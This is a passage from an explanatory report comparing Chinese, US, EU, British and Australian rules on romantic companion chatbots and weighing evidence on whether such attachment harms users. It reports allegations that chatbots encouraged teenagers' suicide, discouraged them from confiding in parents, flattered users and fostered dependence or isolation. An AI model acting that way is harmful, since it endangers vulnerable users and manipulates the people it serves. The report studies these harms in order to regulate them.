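Chinese officials had other reasons to act, and they wrote mostly about those. Singer and Sheehan found that people in Chinese policy circles often cite the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI persona. Dong and Wang describe June 2025 reports in Chinese media that a chat app called Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Jia and Long (2026), in *Quick Comments on the Draft Interim Measures*, cite media reports that extreme incidents had hastened the regulation. In September 2025, three months before the draft, a Chinese standards body listed addiction to humanlike AI as a risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

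China was also regulating addiction long before it wanted a higher birth rate. It limited minors' online gaming in 2007, when the one-child policy was still in force. Today it restricts their gaming hours much more tightly and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. Singer and Sheehan see the companion rules as the first use of these tools on AI.

Han Kun's lawyers point out that within a few weeks that spring, Chinese authorities published the Measures, rules on ethics reviews for AI, standards for humanoid robots and a draft regulation on digital humans. A wish to raise the birth rate would not explain a safety standard for robots. The lawyers see one concern behind all four documents, which is how humanlike machines might affect people's minds, behaviour and social relationships.

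Some of the Measures' text may come from a California law. *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* (2026), a commentary first published by CNA, cites Jeremy Daum's observation that the Measures closely mirror that law in places. California is not campaigning to raise its birth rate, so the features the two share, such as break reminders and suicide protocols, need no demographic explanation. But the California law has nothing like the Chinese rule on emotional dependence and real relationships, which is the part that makes people suspect a demographic motive.

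The evidence suggests that China would have regulated companion chatbots even if its birth rate were not low. Concern about births may still have made officials more willing to act, or led them to emphasize real relationships more. The CAC's February campaign makes that plausible, but the case for it rests on inference and the judgment of outside experts.

It is easier to defend the claim that the rules serve pronatalism, whatever their motive. Anyone who wants more marriages should welcome a rule against chatbots that damage real relationships, and young adults are the main users. Just Security cites a forecast in which people aged 18 to 24 make up about 65% of China's companion market. But the rules may not lead to more marriages, because a woman who loses her virtual boyfriend does not necessarily find a man she wants to marry. Shen told the Times that regulating AI was "just treating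 a symptom", because gender norms and loneliness in big cities drive women to chatbots.

### What would settle it

Drafting records would be the best evidence of the regulation's purpose. Either a memo projecting the effect of companion apps on marriage or the health commission's comments on the draft would greatly strengthen the demographic theory. China seldom publishes such documents, so for now outsiders will have to watch how officials enforce the rules.

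If births matter to the CAC, it would probably pursue romantic apps for adults harder than equally absorbing apps for friendship or for the elderly. Its inspectors might also count a user's loss of interest in dating as damage to real relationships. If the CAC is concerned about dependence instead, they would probably look at hours of use, failed attempts to stop and users' distress, whatever role the character plays. The technical standard that officials have promised will provide similar evidence, since its drafters must decide whether romance needs stricter treatment than other kinds of companionship. Extending the minors' ban to adults would also support the birth-rate theory, although officials might do that out of prudishness alone.

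Researchers would need different evidence to find out whether the rules raise births. They could follow people who lost a chatbot partner on Doubao or Qianwen in July, compare them with similar users of apps that kept their characters, and count the marriages and children in each group over several years. Even a clear rise in births would not show what officials intended.

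## What do American laws say about romantic behaviour by chatbots?

American states have mostly left adults free to have romantic relationships with chatbots and have aimed their rules about romance at minors. The strictest is New York's second companion law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars companies from letting a chatbot claim a personal relationship with anyone in the state until the company has checked that the person is an adult.

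### The deaths behind the laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. Senator Padilla's office in California, which promoted that state's first companion chatbot law, says Setzer had formed a romantic, sexual and emotional relationship with a chatbot. It also says the chatbot did not direct him to help when he told it he was struggling. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

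Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot encouraged him, though they do not allege a romance. They also say it brought up suicide many times as often as he did, according to *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026).

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by Garcia and by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not publish the terms, and no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. Legislators have therefore been acting on allegations and chat logs rather than court findings.

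A law about romantic companions would have covered the chatbot Setzer used, but it might not have covered ChatGPT, the general-purpose assistant Raine used. New York regulated only companion chatbots in 2025 and extended its rules to most chatbots in 2026.

States have also sued without waiting for new laws. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that Kentucky's attorney general reportedly filed the first state suit against a companion chatbot company. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. The states say ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Arizona's suit alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

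### The first companion laws

New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces the text, under which a companion must do all of the following:

- remember earlier conversations and preferences in order to personalise the relationship;
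- ask unprompted questions about emotions;
- keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law defines human relationships to include "intimate, romantic or platonic interactions or companionship". A chatbot's romantic behaviour can therefore help bring it under the law, but the law doesn't restrict that behaviour. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks these rules, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

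California followed with SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it the first such law with protections designed for minors. Besides the break reminders and the limits on sexually explicit images, the law requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

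Unlike New York, California lets injured people sue. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable lawyers' fees, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. But California's SB 243 doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a fourteen-year-old that it loves him, as long as the chatbot avoids sexual content and gives the required notices.

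James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions with a child. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban for minors. He promised to work on another bill the following year, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

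### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. State senator Kristen Gonzalez had developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot has one if, at any point in a conversation, its design leads it to:

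1. suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority;
3. present something as its personal opinion, or make an emotional appeal;
4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, in a question or otherwise;
6. use health information or personal matters that it learned from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
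7. deceive minors about being a machine that cannot feel;
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage the user to keep secrets about their chats, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help;
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
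12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

These rules prohibit almost everything a virtual boyfriend does. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells the devoted surgeon character, "I missed you today." If the character replies that he missed her too, he has claimed an emotion and implied a relationship. Calling her the most fascinating person he has ever met would be flattery. He cannot even ask on Wednesday how Tuesday's job interview went, because that would use a personal matter from an earlier session.

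Fiction is harder to classify. A chatbot that helps a teenager write a love story about two other people makes no claim about itself. If it plays the teenager's lover in the story, it probably implies a personal relationship, even though both treat it as a game, and the law has no exception for role play.

The memory rule also affects conversations that aren't romantic. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. The law doesn't define a "session", so reopening the app after five minutes might count as starting a new one.

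New York's law restricts how chatbots use sensitive information about a minor's health, but a company may still store it. Governor Hochul exaggerated this rule when she signed the bill. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes her as saying that chatbots could no longer "keep" such information.

### Adults get the children's version first

Section 1801 applies the bans to every user in New York unless the operator does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by never asking users their age, and an adult who hasn't been through an age check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

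Once the company has properly established that a user is an adult, the twelve bans no longer apply, so the chatbot may tell the user it loves them, remember an anniversary and flatter them. It still has to follow Article 47 if it meets that law's definition of a companion.

The attorney general can make rules about how companies check ages. Until such rules are in force, companies must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. They can accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

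So the thirty-year-old woman who is happy with her chatbot partner can keep him in New York, but only if she goes through an age check. The law is still meant to protect children, since it doesn't address whether the relationship is good for her. But a company that finds age checks too expensive or unpopular could give everyone the restricted version, and adults would then lose their partners even though no law requires it.

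The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Private individuals cannot sue under the final law.

### How "romantic partner" left the bill

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have barred a chatbot from suggesting that it had a relationship with the user "such as romantic partner, friend, family member, coach or counselor". The final law replaces these examples with the general terms "personal relationship", "professional relationship" and "authority figure role".

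The change makes little difference to romance, because a romantic relationship is plainly a personal one. The final text never uses the word "romantic", although its definition of an AI companion refers to Article 47, which does. Reports that the law bans romantic claims are still right about its effect. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) lists romantic relationships among those a chatbot may not claim to have with a child, and Hochul spoke of "boyfriends and girlfriends".

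The legislature also made more important changes. It dropped provisions in the first version that prohibited chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", allowed injured people to sue for punitive damages, and made the developers of the underlying model liable even if another company ran the chatbot. It also dropped a rule for cases where a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, which required the court to presume that the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. But it made the flattery rule stricter. The January text covered only flattery that took priority over a user's safety, while the final law covers any flattery.

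### Is the New York law too broad?

The new law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Article 47 exempts products that companies design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, but the new law exempts them only if they cannot discuss anything else.

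Business groups objected strongly. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written against an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council argues that the bill would effectively keep minors from using essential tools, such as a tutoring program that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The council also says that New York should have tested Article 47 first, and complains that the bill has no exemption for education. The legislature met some of the council's demands by removing the pronoun ban, the private suits and the developers' liability. However, the final law has no general exemption for education, and the tutor's remark could still count as an opinion or as flattery.

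Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, still calls the law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group says companies might have to restrict homework help and coding assistants, and raises free-speech concerns that a court may have to settle. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a child tells a chatbot about being bullied and it says it is proud of them for speaking up, the reply could count as either encouragement or illegal flattery.

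The bill's supporters answer that children confide in chatbots regardless of what the products are sold for. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that students who begin with schoolwork and move on to personal subjects tend to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for advice or help when they were sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, invoked Raine's death in reply to the opposition. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, he said lawmakers "cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and say they aren't taking children's safety seriously. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

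This is a good argument for covering general-purpose assistants, but it doesn't justify every restriction placed on them. Raine's death is a reason to stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide or secrecy, but not much of a reason to stop it from praising an essay or remembering an allergy. The legislature could have kept the wide definition and written narrower bans on opinions, flattery and memory. The attorney general may be able to clarify the enacted bans by regulation, but cannot repeal them.

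### California turns to audits

California took another approach in its second law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law grew partly out of a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed together in January, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have prohibited manipulative designs that "simulate romantic relationships" with minors. They stopped the campaign after child-safety groups argued for the ordinary legislative process. The State Assembly committee that examined SB 1119 said the bill was meant to build on their proposal.

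SB 1119 addresses romance more openly than New York's final text. According to a summary from Senator Padilla's office, an operator is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent several kinds of output to children, including:

- romantic role play;
- excessive praise or flattery;
- emotional manipulation that tends to make children rely on the chatbot and withdraw from friends and family.

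According to the summary, the chatbot by default sends children no notifications, limits their time and has a restricted memory, and only a parent can change these settings. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the operator must alert the parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

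Operators must also assess the risks to children every year and undergo an independent audit, although GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that the audit reports stay confidential. DanvilleSanRamon reports that Newsom signed separate bills that set standards for AI auditors and suspend for four years the sale of chatbot toys for children under 16.

The duty to take "reasonable measures" gives a California company a defence that a New York company lacks. If its chatbot unexpectedly tells a child that it loves them, the California company can point to its testing and safeguards. New York's law covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" and has no wording about reasonable efforts, so a single bad reply might break it. That standard is demanding because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's replies.

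### The other states

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The comparison predates both SB 1119 and New York's second law. Its main types of rule would affect a romance in different ways:

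| Rule | States | What it means for a romance |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to AI | All twelve | The chatbot may still profess love |
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All twelve | The conversation changes only in a crisis |
| Never expressly claim to be human, to any user | Washington | An adult's virtual girlfriend may not say she is a real woman |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulation of minors | Most | The chatbot may not foster a minor's dependence |
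| Keep minors from a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" listed harms | Connecticut | A company may have to exclude minors altogether |
| Make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages | Colorado and, for some features, Georgia | Adults may face an age check |

Washington's rule is unusual because it protects adults as well as minors. It targets deception, so it is a form of consumer protection. A companion chatbot in Washington may tell an adult "I love you", but it may not claim to be human. Several other states prohibit that claim only when the user is a minor.

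Connecticut's test resembles the one Newsom vetoed in California. Most states judge a company by what it did to prevent harmful replies, but Connecticut judges it by what its chatbot could foreseeably do. That test is hard to pass because a determined teenager can often coax a language model into saying things its makers tried to prevent. Even a company with good safeguards might decide it is safest to refuse minors. The words "reasonably foreseeable" give companies some protection, but how much will depend on how officials and courts read them.

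Most state laws cover only humanlike chatbots that keep up a relationship over several conversations, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. A teenager who treats a general-purpose assistant as a boyfriend is therefore more likely to have some protection in those five states.

### Congress and the threat of pre-emption

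Congress has not enacted a rule on chatbots and romance. The strictest bill before it, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from using companion chatbots. The CHAT Act 2.0, which Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July 2026, would let minors use companions but bar romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It would also require age checks, usage limits and a warning to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Because it sets separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots, it would avoid some of the problems businesses see in New York's law.

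The House of Representatives passed a milder package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. It would make chatbots disclose that they are AI. The Senate has a competing package that would also require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the KIDS Act's future in the Senate as uncertain.

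Much of the dispute is about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. This one told officials to propose federal legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. New York's second law is presented as a child-safety law, but a challenger might point out that it also restricts adults who have not proved their age.

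The House package has no clause overriding state AI laws. Its supporters say states could still adopt stronger protections, but 44 state attorneys general, including New York's Letitia James, warned that the package could limit their power to enforce such protections. Many Senate Republicans and technology companies want a clause that overrides state AI laws. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

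## What do Europe, Britain and Australia require, and how would one conversation fare under each law?

The European Union, Britain and Australia all let companies offer romantic chatbots to adults. The EU makes providers tell users they are talking to an AI, and prohibits manipulation likely to cause serious harm. Britain and Australia concentrate on pornography and other material unsuitable for children. None has a rule like China's or New York's that specifically stops a chatbot from acting as a minor's partner.

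### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few practices outright. Two of these bans, in force since February 2025, could apply to companion chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

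For companion chatbots, the harm condition matters most. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe two companion apps with similar designs. One uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicide. The Commission cites this as an example of the psychological harm covered by the first ban. The other app is also humanlike and gets people to use it more, but Article 5 does not prohibit it because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A company may therefore build a lovable character that holds people's attention, as long as it isn't likely to do them significant harm.

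The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its responses more highly when it uses them. Unplanned sycophancy could therefore break the ban. But a provider that has taken appropriate precautions is not in breach if the behaviour is incidental.

Proving a breach would be difficult because a regulator has to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the user's behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how features such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship might hurt people, but it presents most of these links as untested hypotheses. Regulators don't have to wait for the harm to happen, but they need evidence that it is likely.

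The case is easier to make when the user is a child. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof that the system impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission considers children especially prone to attachment to AI, and recommends caution when the risk to them is uncertain. One of its examples is a humanlike system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and distorts their understanding of human relationships. A virtual boyfriend for a thirteen-year-old could easily fit that description.

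A lonely adult has less protection. The Commission does not count loneliness as a "specific" social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits loneliness can therefore break only the first ban, which applies only if the company uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

### Telling Europeans that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of their first interaction. Providers can skip the notice if this is already obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly. A computer-controlled character in a single-player video game can qualify, but a companion app open to the general public can't, because its users may include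 children and others who find it harder to tell an AI from a person. Giving the notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough.

The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots. For AI companions, it says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" because users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, but it sets no interval. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

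These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The duty to disclose took effect in August regardless.

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic pictures, audio, video and text, so a virtual girlfriend's selfies and voice messages need them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

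National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on. A romance on ChatGPT would therefore come under the AI Office, while one on a small app that uses another company's model would usually come under a national regulator.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

A character that sulks until the user renews a subscription may not cause enough harm to break the AI Act, but existing EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. Consumer law is probably the better tool against a company that uses affection to sell things, although it does little about a free romance that takes up all of someone's evenings.

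On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing those rules with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would re-enact the existing law as a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add nearly twenty new obligations. The proposal relies heavily on the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act, so it is not yet binding.

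The Commission wants people to be able to turn off addictive features, such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage extra purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). A video app could easily do this, but in a companion app the feature that keeps people coming back may be the character's warmth, which is also what they came for. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They also leave open whether it would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

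### Italy's case against Replika

The best-known European action against a companion chatbot predates the AI Act and relied on data protection law. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of Italian users of its chatbot Replika. A chatbot cannot converse without processing what people tell it, so the order effectively shut Replika down in Italy.

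The Garante objected that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender but did not check their age. The app did not block people even when they made clear they were under age, and some of its replies were sexually inappropriate for children. The Garante also found that Luka could not justify its use of children's data by a contract with them, because children cannot validly enter into such a contract.

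In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on condition that Luka made changes, including to its age checks and privacy notice. The investigation continued, and in April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the order Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no age verification, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante still found faults in the age check Luka had since introduced. When it announced the fine in May, it also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

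The fine is well over a hundred times the largest one available under China's companion rules. The Garante worried about emotionally fragile users, but the breaches it punished concerned data and age checks. It did not decide whether a chatbot may tell an adult that it loves them, and a company could fix every breach and still sell virtual girlfriends to adults. The case shows that a regulator can stop a companion service quickly without a special law on chatbots, though the final decision took more than two years.

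### Britain's gap

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was designed for social media, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that if users can create chatbot characters and share them with others, as on Character.AI, whatever those characters generate counts as user content. The service must then protect everyone from illegal material, and children from material such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. A chatbot that can produce pornography needs highly effective age checks.

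A private companion chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not search the web, cannot produce pornography and does not let users share content. Whether the Act covers a virtual boyfriend can therefore depend on whether another user wrote and shared him, even though this makes no difference to the person in love with him.

The gap became a political issue in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where many of the images appeared, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. In February the government promised to amend its Crime and Policing Bill so that the Act's duties on illegal content would cover all chatbot providers. It also said it would consult on limiting children's use of chatbots.

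The promised amendment would extend the duties on illegal content to every chatbot. It isn't a crime for a chatbot to tell someone it is their girlfriend, so the amendment would not settle what a chatbot may say about love, even to a child.

### Australia's codes

Australia's rules explicitly cover companion chatbots. The technology industry wrote them as part of the nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, and eSafety, the national online safety regulator, enforces them. The codes also cover services such as app stores, search engines and social media, so a child who gets past one check should meet another. The chatbot rules took effect in March 2026, and eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) gives 27 June as the start date for some age-check duties.

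A companion service that can generate sexually explicit or other age-inappropriate material must either stop the chatbot from generating it or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. The service must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety (2026).

Adults keep their access to legal adult content but may have to prove their age. The regulator, eSafety, says in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that the checks must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and that the service, not the government, will run them. As in New York, a company might find it cheaper to give everyone the restricted version.

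Small companies may also struggle to supervise their chatbots. In October 2025 eSafety sent four companion chatbot companies legal notices requiring them to explain how they protect children. eSafety said two of the services, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators.

The codes cover specific types of material, which do not include affection. A companion that tells a twelve-year-old "I love you" in an otherwise innocent conversation does not appear to break the codes, even if the child comes to depend on it.

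### One conversation under five sets of rules

Suppose a user has been talking to a companion app for two and a half hours and writes, "I love you, you are the only one I talk to. Are you my girlfriend?" The persona says yes. Nothing in the conversation is sexual, and the user has shown no sign of suicidal thinking. The table compares how each law would apply if the user were 16 and if the user were 27.

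| Rules | The "yes" to a 16-year-old | The "yes" to a 27-year-old | What the user must see | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Forbidden | Allowed, unless excessive catering induces dependence and damages real relationships | AI notice; a time reminder at two hours; a further warning if the provider finds excessive dependence | How an adult's partner expresses affection |
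| New York, from January 2027 | Forbidden | Allowed after an approved age check, otherwise forbidden | AI notice at the start and again at three hours | Whether to offer romance to verified adults |
| California | Allowed by SB 243; SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent romantic role play | Allowed | Known minors: AI notice, and a break reminder at three hours. Adults: AI notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for human | How to keep romance away from minors; the whole romance for adults |
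| European Union | Allowed, unless the system exploits the user's age and significant harm is likely | Allowed, unless the system manipulates the user and significant harm is likely | AI notice at the start, and probably periodic reminders | How often to remind users, and what the persona says about love |
| Australia | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps after an age check | Crisis and mental health information | The romance itself, if it stays free of restricted material |

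In China, the 16-year-old's provider was already breaking the law before the question came up, because it may not offer a minor a virtual partner. It should have switched the user to the minors' mode, which must also offer regular reminders of reality and time limits. In New York, the reply itself breaks the law because it claims a personal relationship.

After two and a half hours, only China's time limit has passed. New York and California don't require the next notice for another half hour. China's reminder doesn't have to interrupt the romance much. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 18 lets the provider deliver it in a pop-up or in the dialogue, so the chatbot girlfriend could mention that it is getting late.

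The words "you are the only one I talk to" are harder to deal with, because they could be a sign of dependence or the user might just have had a quiet week. A Chinese provider that takes them as a sign of excessive dependence must issue its warning, and the Commission's guidelines would also favour a reminder. The American crisis rules don't apply, because loneliness alone doesn't indicate suicidal thoughts.

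"Are you my girlfriend?" is about the relationship, and many people who ask it know they are talking to software. An EU provider could reasonably argue that the question does not concern the chatbot's nature. But the software cannot easily tell whether a user is playing or confused, so the safer reply would be "Yes, and I'm an AI." That would deal with the risk of deception in Europe. It would not help a New York company whose chatbot is talking to a 16-year-old, because the chatbot would still be claiming a relationship.

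The answer also depends on what the provider knows about the user's age. If the 16-year-old claims to be 27, a New York company cannot rely on that claim. California's SB 243 gives special protections only to users the operator knows to be minors, so the 16-year-old could lose them by lying. China's Measures do not specify how providers should identify minors.

Now suppose the persona had answered, "Yes, and you don't need anyone else." In China this answer would be evidence that the provider was damaging an adult's real relationships. In the EU it would help a regulator argue that the system was manipulative, though the regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely. New York's ban on encouraging isolation would not cover a 27-year-old who has passed an age check, so the persona could repeat the answer every night without breaching the new law.

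## Does romantic attachment to a chatbot harm people, and does ending it?

Nobody has shown that romantic attachment to a chatbot harms adults in general, and some people value what they get from it. People who use chatbots for companionship tend to report lower well-being, but many of them were probably lonely before they began. The evidence is stronger that ending the relationship suddenly hurts people, although nobody knows how long the hurt lasts.

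Most researchers have studied companionship of every kind, or ordinary use of ChatGPT, so their results bear on romance only indirectly.

### What people gain

The best evidence of benefit concerns loneliness. In one study, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that ran on GPT-4. Drawing on that work, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that such conversations can ease loneliness because people feel heard. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the benefit as relief from "state" loneliness, or how lonely a person feels at the moment. That relief is real even if the person still has nobody to call the next day.

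Some users may benefit much more. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts, so they cannot show what would have happened without Replika. But if even a few of these users are right that Replika helped them, taking it away could be dangerous.

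Chen (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied romance in particular, using interviews and diaries from 16 young adults. Participants said their AI relationships had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental health disorders and taught them social skills. They also said they had come to expect more of future partners and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well. But they compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said it left them less interested in romance with people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

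A regulator would want to step in if it asked these people only whether they could stop, but not if it asked only about their well-being.

A companion chatbot can also help someone through a difficult few months. Song Wenxin, the Chengdu designer who suspected that the Chinese rules were about births, told Fortune that she knew nobody her own age when she moved to the city for her first job. She needed someone experienced who could put up with her, and an AI filled that role, though she says she was never very attached to it.

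### Why surveys can mislead

Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 sociable ones. Thirty of the lonely people and ten of the sociable ones start using a companion chatbot, and it has no effect on any of them. In a survey, 75% of users would be lonely, against 44% of non-users. The results would look much the same if chatbots made people lonely. Depression or a divorce could also make people lonely and lead them to seek out a companion.

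This problem affects the 2025 survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves, although more intensive use in general went with higher well-being. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship, as we would expect if lonely people seek out chatbots. The researchers also found no sign that a chatbot made up for a lack of friends, since users with small social networks were no better off if they used it as a companion.

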